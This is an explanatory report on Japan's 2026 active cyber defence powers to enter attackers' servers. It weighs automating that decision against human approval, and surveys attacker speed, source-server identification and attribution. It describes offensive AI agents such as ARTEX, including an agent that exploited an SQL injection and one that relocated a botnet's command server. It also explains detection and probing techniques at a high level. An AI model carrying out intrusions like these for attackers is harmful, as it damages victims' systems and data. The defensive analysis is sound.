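# AI in active cyber defence: automated action against attackers' servers and the human decision to act

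## What it means to disable an attacker's server

Active cyber defence means acting beyond the defender's own network to stop an attack. In August 2026 Yoichi Iida, the National Cyber Director, who leads this work in Japan, told the news agency Kyodo that it was "inevitable" that the country would use sophisticated AI for it. He said the government had to consider "how to advance automation" while making sure that people stayed involved in the final decision. The Star's *Japan eyes using cutting-edge AI under preemptive cyber defence policy*, which carried the interview, adds that he did not name concrete steps. His reason was that attackers with AI may soon exploit new software flaws far faster than before. He also cautioned against relying on any single AI model, after a US order in June had suspended access to some.

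The remark matters because Japan's police and its military, the Self-Defense Forces, now have the power to enter servers when they detect signs of a cyberattack and to delete harmful programs there. They have had this power since 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). Iida's office develops the detailed rules for it, according to his speaker's biography, Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr Iida Yoichi*. In November, after a wave of data breaches, the government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million). The measures include a greater capability to enter hackers' servers and, separately, a team of experts at the economy ministry who will use AI to counter hackers and find weaknesses in networks, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). It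 is still unsettled whether AI will have any part in entering the servers.

### The machines between attacker and victim

Suppose someone wants to steal files from an electricity company in Osaka. Connecting directly from home would reveal an address that the company could block and the police could trace. So the attacker rents a virtual server, which is part of a computer in a data centre, and works from there. The server sends the traffic through a chain of hijacked home routers, the last of which is in Japan. The company's records then show a login from an ordinary Japanese broadband connection.

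This layout is typical of the networks that China-linked groups use, according to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from the British cyber security agency NCSC-UK, co-signed by Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. The rented server is the entry node, the routers in the middle are traversal nodes, and the exit node is usually in the same region as the target. A machine that passes on an attacker's traffic in this way is called a relay. Most relays are home and small-office routers, but some are web cameras, video recorders or storage devices. Many are so old that their makers no longer issue security updates.

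Once inside, the attacker leaves a program on the company's computers. The program fetches instructions from a command-and-control server, which may also collect the stolen files. The same kind of server can direct a botnet, a large group of infected devices under one attacker's control. According to Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*, attackers used command servers to coordinate the attacks that disrupted baggage checks at Japan Airlines and online banking at MUFG Bank around New Year 2025. Those attacks flooded many servers at once with more requests than the machines could answer, but stole nothing.

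All of these machines are source servers, in the sense that an attack is launched, directed or relayed from them, but the attacker may own none of them. The rented server belongs to a hosting company, the router belongs to a household, and even the command server often runs on an ordinary cloud service. The phrase "the attacker's server" is therefore loose, and it obscures the fact that acting against the server may mean interfering with someone else's property. *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (Jxck, 2026), an engineer's guide to the new Japanese laws, illustrates this with an American case from 2024. The US government accessed routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had infected, and removed the malicious program. The routers belonged to ordinary people, so without legal authority the clean-up could itself have looked like unauthorised access.

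The layout also affects how much a single action can achieve. One network of this type, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Several groups may share a network, and its operators add new devices as old ones drop out, so NCSC-UK expects fixed lists of bad addresses to work less well than they used to. Cleaning one router has little effect on such a network. Stopping a command server has more, because every infected device that depends on it stops receiving instructions, though an attacker who has prepared a spare server can switch to it.

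Most of the machines are also in other countries. The expert panel that advised the Japanese government on the new powers (サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた有識者会議) wrote in *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言* (2024) that attackers often arrange command servers and hijacked devices in several layers, and that most of these are thought to be abroad, where Japan cannot enforce its laws. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4% of the attack packets that Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses. A source address identifies only the last machine in the chain, so this figure is weak evidence of where the attackers themselves are, but it suggests that a Japanese officer who sets out to disable a source server will usually be dealing with a machine in another country.

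### From blocking traffic to entering the server

A defender who has found the command server in the Osaka case can deal with it in several ways, which the table lists from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What happens | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | The company, or its internet provider, refuses data from the server's address | The server keeps running, and the attacker can return from another address |
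| Redirecting traffic | A provider or domain registry steers the infected computers' messages to a machine that the defender controls | The malicious program stays on the infected computers |
| Asking the hosting company to act | The company that rents out the server switches it off | The company may refuse or answer slowly, and the attacker can rent elsewhere |
| Seizing a domain or server | Under a legal order, the authorities take over the hardware, or the domain name by which infected computers find it | The order has force only where a court or police force has jurisdiction |
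| Entering the server | Officials connect to the machine without its owner's consent and delete or stop the harmful program | The weakness that let the attacker in may still be there |

Strictly speaking, blocking at the company's own firewall is not active defence, because nothing happens outside the company's network. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, a Nippon.com article, compares that older approach to siege warfare, in which the defender waits behind the walls. Requests to hosting companies and seizures are both forms of takedown, which means removing attack infrastructure by any means. The subject here is entry into the server, which Japanese law calls access and neutralisation. The milder measures serve as alternatives to judge it against.

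*Active Cyber Defense Operations*, from the European think tank interface, argues that the debate tends to be reduced to a choice between highly intrusive operations and no change at all, although the measures differ so much that each needs its own examination. Some people in that debate regard "active cyber defence" as a euphemism that governments use to make offensive operations respectable. The language used in Japan gives this view some support. The National Security Strategy of 2022 referred to "intrusion" into attackers' servers, but the expert panel replaced the word with "access", which it considered a more objective description of activity on a network. On the day the powers took effect, a senior figure in the administration told reporters that in cyberspace they were comparable to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*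 (2026).

Japan had used milder measures for years. The expert panel mentions voluntary takedowns with the cooperation of server administrators, public naming of attackers, and publication of their methods. It judged these measures insufficient on their own, partly because a skilled intruder can hide in a network and choose when to attack, causing damage that spreads immediately. Criminal procedure did not fit either, because an investigator who seeks a warrant after an incident is too late to prevent it. The panel also noted that other countries were already entering servers, but this is a weaker argument because it shows only that the practice exists. The case for entry rests on situations in which nobody with lawful control of the server will act in time. If a hosting company will switch the server off within an hour, there seems to be little reason to break into it.

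People who have followed the Japanese laws closely disagree about what officials may do once inside an attacker's server, and even about whether they need to enter it. Dai Mochinaga, a professor at Shibaura Institute of Technology who testified in support of the legislation, told Communications of the ACM that the measures would cause no physical damage or "functional loss to target systems". The Nippon.com article, however, gives the example of the Japanese authorities flooding an attacker's server with requests until it stops working, which would ordinarily count as functional loss. The law is compatible with both accounts if it follows the advice of the panel, which recommended a general power to take whatever immediate measures the danger required, within the limits of necessity and proportion, rather than a statutory list of techniques.

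How intrusive a measure is also depends on the test used. The *Active Cyber Defense Operations Case Studies Cheat Sheets* from interface propose reversibility as one test, because an operation that can be undone limits the damage when something goes wrong. By that test, a flood of requests is fairly mild because the server recovers when the flood stops, whereas deleting a file is permanent unless someone has kept a copy. By Mochinaga's test, loss of function, the flood is more intrusive than the deletion, at least if the deletion goes to plan. The expert panel asked the government to prepare for operations that go wrong, either because officials neutralise an unrelated server by mistake or because deleting the harmful program from the right server leaves the whole machine unusable. In the second case, anyone else who relies on the machine, such as a clinic whose appointment system it hosts,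 would also lose service.

### The work that software could do, and the decision

How intrusive a measure is and how much of it is automated are separate matters. Dorothy Denning and Bradley Strawser distinguished them in 2013, classifying active defences by the scope of their effects, the type of effects, the degree of cooperation from those affected, and the degree of automation. Dittrich, of the University of Washington Tacoma, reproduces their scheme in lecture slides. A spam filter is almost wholly automatic and does little harm. Officers who spend a week breaking into a foreign server by hand use hardly any automation, but their work is very intrusive. Iida's remark raises the possibility of a measure that is both intrusive and largely automatic.

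*Active Cyber Defense*, a paper setting out a vision for real-time defence, divides the work into sensing, sense-making, decision-making and acting. It points out that these steps can take place far apart, for example with sensing in Hawaii and the decision at US Cyber Command. If the steps can be separated in this way, different people could carry them out, and software could carry out some of them.

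In the Osaka case, the first task is detection, which means noticing that a computer at the electricity company is sending small, regular messages to an unfamiliar address. Analysis then establishes whether the address is a command server, who else uses it, and what the malicious program is built to do. Next, someone or something recommends a course of action, such as a request to the hosting company or deletion of the program, and estimates the side effects. For deletion, execution means connecting to the server, finding the program and removing it. AI could in principle take on any of these tasks. The decision comes between recommendation and execution, when someone with authority accepts that this machine, belonging to this owner, will be entered now.

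The case for automating detection is largely settled. The expert panel wrote in 2024 that people could not examine all the communications data the new system would collect, and should not, for privacy reasons, so machines would have to do the first sorting. But it wanted people with specialist skills to choose the method by judging each situation as it arose, and it suggested that senior officials take part in approving measures. The panel was trying to avoid both political micromanagement and unlimited discretion for the operators, and was not considering whether an AI system might be given such discretion.

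The decision depends more on the other tasks than this division implies. A person who approves an entry relies on the analysis that identified the server and on a recommendation that may have left out other options. If software did both, it has influenced the decision even if a person gives the final approval.

Three arrangements describe how a person can stand in relation to the action itself.

With a **human in the loop**, the system takes no action against a server until a person approves it. Software traces the command server, gathers the evidence and prepares the commands that would delete the program. The server keeps running until a police officer reads the file and agrees, so the system does nothing if nobody is on duty.

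With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, software works through a list of 400 infected routers, removing the same program from each. An operator notices that some routers are not coming back online and stops the run at number 60, which is too late for the owners of the first 60.

Under **full automation**, the system acts with no person approving or watching. This is common on a defender's own network, where a firewall learns what normal traffic looks like and cuts off an unusual connection, and an administrator reads about it later. NCSC-UK advises larger organisations to consider machine learning that can "detect and block anomalies" at the edge of their networks. With a fully automated operation against the command server, software would find the machine, enter it and delete the program, and officials would learn of the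 operation from a log.

Iida's wording most naturally suggests a human in the loop, but it could also cover pre-authorisation, in which a person approves a class of actions in advance under stated conditions. For example, an official might approve on Monday the removal of one known program from any router that carries it, and software might then enter thousands of routers by Friday. The official would have approved a rule, but nobody would have considered any particular router. It is unclear from the interview whether this would count as human involvement in the final decision.

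Keio University professor Tsuchiya, who served on a government expert panel on active cyber defence, argues in News On Japan's *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult* that nations cannot leave cyber conflict to computers fighting one another, because unexpected situations will keep arising. A rule approved in advance covers only the situations its author foresaw. If people are kept involved to handle the unexpected, someone has to be there when the software reaches the router, with enough time and information to say no.

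## Why speed is the main argument for automation

Human approval of an operation is useful only if it comes while the attack can still be stopped. Suppose an official in Tokyo needs a day to study the evidence about the command server in the Osaka case. If the attacker copies the files before lunch and abandons the server by evening, the approval comes too late. In August, Iida gave speed as his reason for wanting AI. In November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers that a rapid response was essential in the era of AI-generated attacks, according to ABC News.

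The strength of the argument depends on which interval one measures. Security companies publish figures on how soon attackers exploit a software flaw and how quickly they move through a victim's network. For a government that wants to enter a server abroad, how long attackers keep using the server matters more, but there is very little data on that.

### How fast attackers break in and spread

In 2025 attackers exploited flaws, on average, about seven days before the software's maker released a fix. This estimate comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations worldwide. Because it is a mean, a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could place the average before the fix even if most flaws were exploited after it. The estimate is measured from the release of the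 fix because outsiders rarely know when an attacker discovered a flaw.

Attackers also quickly exploit publicly known flaws. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, reported on 3 August that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Iida told Kyodo that it would be no surprise if the time from discovery to exploitation shrank to a hundredth or a thousandth of what it used to be, The Star reported. An interval of 30 days would shrink to about seven hours or 43 minutes. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured anything like it across attacks in general.

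The usual measure of attackers' speed once they have a foothold is breakout time, the time between compromising the first machine and moving to another. In its February Global Threat Report, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes for the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. According to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), the average was 65% faster than a year earlier, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data within four minutes.

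Mandiant measured a different interval. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which may install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, too fast for a person to do by hand. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the hand-off needs no separate step. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations showed this division of labour, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

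Spies are much slower. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Some intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. A twelve-hour wait for approval hardly matters against someone who has been reading a ministry's email for months. It could matter a great deal once the intruder decides to cause damage, the situation that worried Japan's expert panel.

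Breakout time gives little support to automated entry into other people's servers, although it is the figure most likely to appear in arguments for automated defence. To stop an attacker who spreads in 29 minutes, officials or their software would have to identify the source server, break into it and delete the program in less than half an hour. The victim can cut off its own computer much sooner. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that organisations set up their systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and that staff review the activity afterwards. A company that isolates one of its own computers by mistake can reconnect it. The case for entering a server has to rest on preventing the harm that later attacks from it would do, to the same victim or to others.

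### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the alarm that autumn concerned ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. ARTEX is an AI agent, meaning that a language model plans the steps of an intrusion and carries them out with software tools. It came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI wrote in an alert of 13 November, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It added that people with minimal technical skill could now attack many organisations at once. Attackers used ARTEX to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. After compromising a cloud backup service, they also tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its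 customers. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

A case in Argentina illustrates how little an attacker now has to do. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described it at a conference in November (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacker named a healthcare organisation and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, an old weakness in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command.

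In Japan, the IT company Macnica counted 119 cyberattacks between January and 6 October 2026, compared with 86 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026) reports that about 80 of the 119 came after the start of July. The railway operator JR East lost 1.67 million email addresses, and a ransomware attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier may have exposed data from hundreds of businesses. On 9 October Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters, declared "a state of emergency in cyber space". Macnica's figure covers only the attacks known to one company and does not separate those that involved AI. The rise began in the month ARTEX was released, which suggests a link but does not establish one. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) describes attacks in which AI helped the hackers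 work at a larger scale, though they still got in mainly through old systems and weak security.

The most direct evidence on source servers comes from JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer security incidents. It began an investigation with foreign security firms in early October. By 14 November it had found around 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most hosted tools such as ARTEX and appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files. Some held programs for taking apart smartphone apps. The investigators think attackers studied the apps and then tried to get into company systems through the interfaces the apps use to exchange data with them. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of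 the servers.

A government might want to disable machines like these, but the word "likely" in "likely used" matters because legitimate testers also run ARTEX. Finding the tool on a server does not prove that an attacker controls it.

The British and American warnings are based on incidents that organisations reported, and neither gives a total. On 24 November three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency behind the advisory on hijacked routers, wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named five other tools of the same type and said they work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn instantly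 from failure.

The FBI's December notice widened its earlier warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It calls the technology "super intelligence", the term a US executive order requires in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some attackers therefore already work with a human on the loop and do not need to wait for anyone's approval.

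### How long a source server stays in use

There seem to be no figures on server lifetimes comparable to those on breakout time, only indirect evidence. The FBI attached more than a hundred internet addresses to its December notice and advised readers to check each one before blocking it. Cloud companies assign addresses temporarily, so an address that an attacker used last week may now belong to a harmless service. Kutscher shares the NCSC's doubts about fixed lists of addresses. Both the FBI's notice and Mandiant's report imply that many servers are short-lived, but neither gives a figure in hours or days.

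Counts of ARTEX consoles, the control panels that some users leave reachable from the internet, allow a crude estimate of how long each one stays online. Researchers had identified more than 1,600 of them by early November, according to the FBI alert in JC Post. Another count, relayed by ThreatRoundup, found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, or about 160 a day. If roughly 1,600 were online at any one time, each stayed online for about ten days on average (1,600 divided by 160). This estimate is fragile because the two counts may not have covered the same machines, the total was probably growing, and some of the consoles belonged to researchers. It is still a reason not to assume an average lifetime of one or two days, which would support the argument for automation.

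### What delay costs: an illustrative calculation

The effect of delay is easy to work out once a lifetime is assumed. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that source servers stay in use for 48 hours on average and that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. This means that a server is equally likely to disappear in the next hour however long it has already been running, so the clock can start when the defender first notices it. The share of servers still active after a delay of *d* hours is then

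exp(−*d*/48).

Suppose people do all the work, with analysis taking 30 hours, approval 12 and execution 6, for a total of 48 hours. If server lifetimes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 48 hours, exp(−48/48), or about 37%, of the servers are still active when officials are ready to delete the program. The work on the other 63% is wasted because those servers have already gone.

If software cuts analysis to one hour and execution to half an hour, but a person still takes 12 hours to approve, the total delay falls to 13.5 hours and the share still active rises to 75%. Removing approval as well cuts the delay to 1.5 hours and raises the share to 97%.

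Approval takes a quarter of the total time in the first case and 89% in the second, where the other steps are much faster and approval is no slower. Because approval is then almost the only step left to shorten, automating the analysis creates pressure to automate the decision. Removing only approval from the all-human process would raise the share from 37% to 47%, a gain of ten servers in every hundred. Once software does the other steps, removing approval gains more than twenty.

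The result depends heavily on the assumed lifetime:

| Average lifetime of a server | People do everything (48 hours) | Software analyses and executes, a person approves (13.5 hours) | No approval (1.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | less than 0.1% | 11% | 78% |
| 12 hours | 2% | 32% | 88% |
| 48 hours | 37% | 75% | 97% |
| 10 days | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 30 days | 94% | 98% | 99.8% |

If attackers' servers last 6 hours on average, most will be gone before a 12-hour approval is complete, however fast the analysis is. If they last ten days, roughly the crude estimate from the ARTEX consoles, removing the approver lets the defender reach about five more servers in every hundred. The average can also mislead, because it hides how lifetimes vary. If half the servers lasted 6 hours on average and half lasted 90, the overall average would still be 48 hours, but only 48% would survive a delay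 of 13.5 hours, compared with 75% in the simple model. A government arguing from speed would need to know how lifetimes vary and whether the short-lived servers are the ones that do serious damage.

The calculation also leaves out the option of faster human approval. If the approver answers in two hours instead of twelve, the total delay falls to 3.5 hours, and 93% of servers are still active when their lifetimes average 48 hours. This achieves most of the benefit of removing the person, but it requires qualified people on duty at night. The 12 hours in the example is not an estimate of how long Japan's Oversight Commission, the independent body that must normally approve such operations in advance, would take.

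The number of servers makes this harder. At 30 hours of analysis each, the roughly 1,000 servers in the JPCERT/CC investigation would keep 20 analysts busy for almost nine months, and most of the servers would wait in a queue. Software could clear that queue, but the approver would then receive 1,000 files at once. At half an hour per file, reading them would take one person about three months of full-time work. A two-hour approval is realistic for a handful of important command servers, but much less so for a long list of minor ones.

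The model has two limitations. It counts a server that is still active as a success for the defender, although the server may already have done its harm and the attacker may rebuild elsewhere. It also assumes that time spent on analysis has no benefit. Some of those 30 hours presumably go into confirming that the server is the right one, and a one-hour analysis that picks more wrong machines could be worse than a slow one. But delay also causes mistakes. If 63% of the servers have gone after 48 hours and the hosting companies have rented some of the addresses to new customers, officials who act on two-day-old evidence may break into an innocent customer's machine. A slow process therefore needs a fresh check just before entry, and software can do at least part of that check quickly.

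### Would ordinary security be enough?

A more basic objection is that defenders do not need to enter anyone's server to deal with faster attacks. The NCSC officials wrote that none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks was new, that the tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen. A fast attacker is no more dangerous than a slow one if there are no weaknesses to exploit. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point when he launched its annual report on 3 November. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can now find weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. Mandiant's investigators likewise traced the vast majority of successful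 intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures.

If that is right, a government with limited money would do better to spend it on updates and backups than on breaking into attackers' servers. Updates and backups protect against attacks whoever is behind them, raise no question of foreign law and cannot harm a third party's computer. They also remove much of the time pressure, because officials have time to review the case when an attack has failed.

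But many organisations do not meet this standard and will not meet it soon. The NCSC complains in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses. The standard is also getting harder to meet. Horne noted that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. Installing so many updates in a hurry is also risky. Johnson writes that widespread patching appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States. The victims behind Mandiant's figure of minus seven days had no fix to install, though other precautions, such as keeping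 fewer systems open to the internet, can still help in such cases.

The finding that the attacks were not novel may date quickly too, because it describes what typical attackers did with cheap models up to November. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, one with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital with one part-time technician is unlikely to install them that quickly.

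Many organisations therefore have weaker security than they need, and disabling a source server can protect them for a while. How much this helps depends on what they do with the time. A day may be enough if the hospital installs the missing update before the attacker finds another server, but it achieves little if the hospital has no plan to install the update. This shortfall in security does not by itself justify letting software take over the decision to enter. David Chismon, one of the three NCSC officials, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, in part because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

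## How a server is identified as the source of an attack

Before officials enter a server, they have to know that it is taking part in an attack. Who owns the server and who is behind the attack are separate questions, although people often treat one answer as settling all three. In the Osaka case, the electricity company's records lead to a home router. The router took part in the attack and belongs to a household, but neither fact shows who wanted the files. Working out which person, group or state is responsible is called attribution.

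To disable a server, officials need firm, recent evidence that it took part in the attack. They also need a good idea of who owns it and where it is, because these determine whether a hosting company could switch it off, which country they would be acting in and who else might lose service. They usually don't need to know who the attacker is, since deleting a malicious program stops it whoever installed it. A government that wants to blame a state for the attack needs strong evidence of who gave the orders, in addition to knowing which machines took part.

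Identifying the server overlaps somewhat with identifying the attacker. The expert panel wanted officials to know what kind of group they were facing because officials would have to decide which attacks to act on first. Attribution also matters for countermeasures, one of the legal justifications for entering a server abroad, because a government that relies on it must prove that another state acted wrongfully first. Partly for that reason, the panel expected Japan to find it easier to rely on necessity, a different justification.

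### Finding a suspect address

Identification starts with incident reports from victims and records of network traffic. Operators of critical infrastructure in Japan have had to report incidents since 1 October 2026, the day officials gained the power to enter servers. The government's power to collect communications data starts on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future. Until then, officials may enter servers without the data that the expert panel considered essential for finding them, and they depend largely on information from victims, security companies and foreign partners.

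They also have sensors. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) describes one sensor network, where the most common traffic was scanning of port 23, which the old remote-login service Telnet uses. Some of the scanning had features of Mirai, a malicious program that turns home devices into a botnet. A record like this gives the address of a machine that is probably infected, but not the address of the command server behind it.

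When the traffic data arrives, the panel wants the automatic sorting to start broad and look closer only where something seems wrong. The sorting would rely on addresses and commands sent to machines, not on what people write to each other.

If the records show that a computer at the electricity company contacts the same unfamiliar address every minute, machine learning can help to decide whether the address belongs to a command server. Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Striking Back At Cobalt*, tried to recognise the traffic of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that both security testers and attackers use. An infected computer checks in with its Cobalt Strike server at set intervals, and the attacker can disguise the messages as visits to Amazon or another popular site. Because encryption often hides the content, the researchers trained a model on features such as the size and number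 of the messages. A check-in that brings no new commands has a typical small size, which helps to identify it.

The researchers scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of cases it catches. Average scores ranged from 0.78 to 1. On traffic from real attacks, the model scored 0.99 when it had trained on the disguise being used, and lower when it had not. The early tests also showed that laboratory conditions can make a detector look more accurate than it is. The length of a connection was a strong clue, probably because the laboratory's attack server was close to its victim while the harmless traffic came from real websites. The researchers removed that clue and another that mostly separated Windows computers from Linux ones.

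At this stage, language models read incident reports and pull out addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) includes 24,129 examples of this task in a test for models. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier study that reported 89% accuracy, but concludes that the models are not reliable enough for threat intelligence work. A mistake can be serious, because one wrong digit in an address points to someone else's machine, but ordinary software can easily catch it by checking whether the address appears in the original report.

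### Grouping machines by shared features

Attackers rarely depend on a single server, so analysts look for others that resemble the suspected one. One feature they compare is the TLS fingerprint, which comes from the unencrypted messages two computers exchange when they set up an encrypted connection. These messages cover the encryption methods and options the computers support. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) explains that these choices recur from one connection to the next because they depend on the software and its settings. Two servers that share a rare fingerprint may well run the same attack tool, but a common fingerprint is weak evidence because thousands of unrelated servers may have it.

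A server's network address can also be a clue. In *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined five years of records on botnets made up of routers, cameras and similar devices. Command servers of the Mirai family tended to cluster in blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses, with roughly two per block (about 0.75% of the addresses). These blocks are good places to search, but being in one is not evidence against a particular machine.

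Investigators can also follow an attacker's habits. In July 2026 Cisco's security researchers published the addresses of four relays that they linked to a Chinese provider of attack infrastructure. Over the summer the four servers closed the ports the attackers had used to control them. In *Confetti Magic*, Wong and Welu (2026) looked for replacements by searching for filenames they had seen on the old relays, using a commercial service that records folders servers leave open to the public. One new address matched. That address appeared in text files on two further servers, and files on one of those pointed to another three.

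As Wong and Welu acknowledge, a filename is weak evidence because anyone can change or copy it. They used it on the assumption that people keep their habits until someone exposes them. The matching filename led them to the new server, but the case against that server rests on what they found there: renamed copies of well-known hacking tools, scanning scripts and login details that appeared to be stolen.

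### Testing the candidate

Investigators next need to establish what each machine does. Of the six servers that Wong and Welu found, the first accepted hidden connections from other machines. The second connected to it and held attack scripts for Windows, and the third held scripts for collecting information from targets, along with lists of target addresses. The evidence about the other three is thinner. One did not yet seem ready for use, and it appeared in a list of machines with open remote desktops that could just as well be a list of targets. The scripts sent data to the last two, but the researchers could not see any files on them. An official deciding whether to enter these machines would need to assess each one separately.

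Wong and Welu mostly read files that the attackers had left in the open, whereas Alam and colleagues contacted the servers. They ran 1,842 malware samples, recorded the first messages that each sent to its command server, and then sent the same messages to other addresses. A machine that replies as the botnet's server would is very probably a command server. The method worked for at least 72% of the samples. In a test on 528 known command servers and 800 harmless ones, it found 74.8% of the command servers, and 98.8% of the machines it flagged were command servers.

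This is stronger evidence than the presence of AI tools, which JPCERT/CC used to identify roughly 1,000 suspected servers, according to The Straits Times. But a probe can miss a server that is still running. Over 20 days, the command servers that Alam and colleagues followed answered only about one probe in ten. A quick check just before entry may therefore get no reply, and officials would not know whether the attacker had left or the server was still running but not answering.

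Positive identifications also go out of date. Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* ("Just six minutes to compromise") describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used an AI agent to move a botnet's command server to a new machine in six minutes. Everything needed to run it fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes. If officials confirmed such a server's address in the morning, the server could be gone from that address by noon.

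### Owner, location and the people behind the attack

Public registration records show which company holds a block of addresses, which is usually enough to find the hosting provider and estimate the server's country. The records do not include the customer's name. In the Confetti Magic case, the four old relays were hosted by companies in Hong Kong and Singapore, while the first two new servers used addresses registered to Jiangsu Sanai, a Chinese internet and hosting company.

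Wong and Welu go much further, concluding that the group is probably a contractor for the provincial office of China's Ministry of State Security and for a military reconnaissance base. They point to Chinese-language comments in the files, to laws that oblige Chinese companies to cooperate with the state, and to the location of the company's office, within 5 km of the ministry's office and 18 km from the base. The distances are poor evidence, since both offices and the base are in or around Nanjing, a city of more than nine million people, though the conclusion may still be right. A hosting company may also know little about what its customers do. The researchers mention that they are American analysts working at a time of tension with China. The case for disabling the first server depends on the evidence that it held attack tools, which none of these doubts weaken.

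Language models have had mixed success at the same inference. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o named the right group, from a list of more than 150, in 63.33% of cases, and in 73.33% when allowed two guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right country in 83.33% of cases, and in every case when allowed two guesses. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 30 cases, in which a single case would change the score by more than three points. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o identified the attacker in only 40.31% of cases, while two far smaller models built for this work reached 79.52% and 83.74%. The difference between GPT-4o's scores in the two papers suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of test.

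Those general models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. However, *AURA* attributes the high score for countries to the model's familiarity with geopolitical patterns. A model that has learned that Russia often attacks Ukraine will usually be right to name Russia when a Ukrainian ministry loses its files, but it will be wrong when another attacker has imitated Russia.

### Why an accurate detector still picks wrong machines

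Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 machines, of which 1,000 are source servers. Its detector flags 99% of the source servers and 0.1% of the rest. It will therefore flag 990 source servers (99% of 1,000) and 999 harmless machines, or false positives (0.1% of 999,000). Although the detector's error rates are low, an official who picks a flagged machine at random has a slightly less than even chance of picking a source server.

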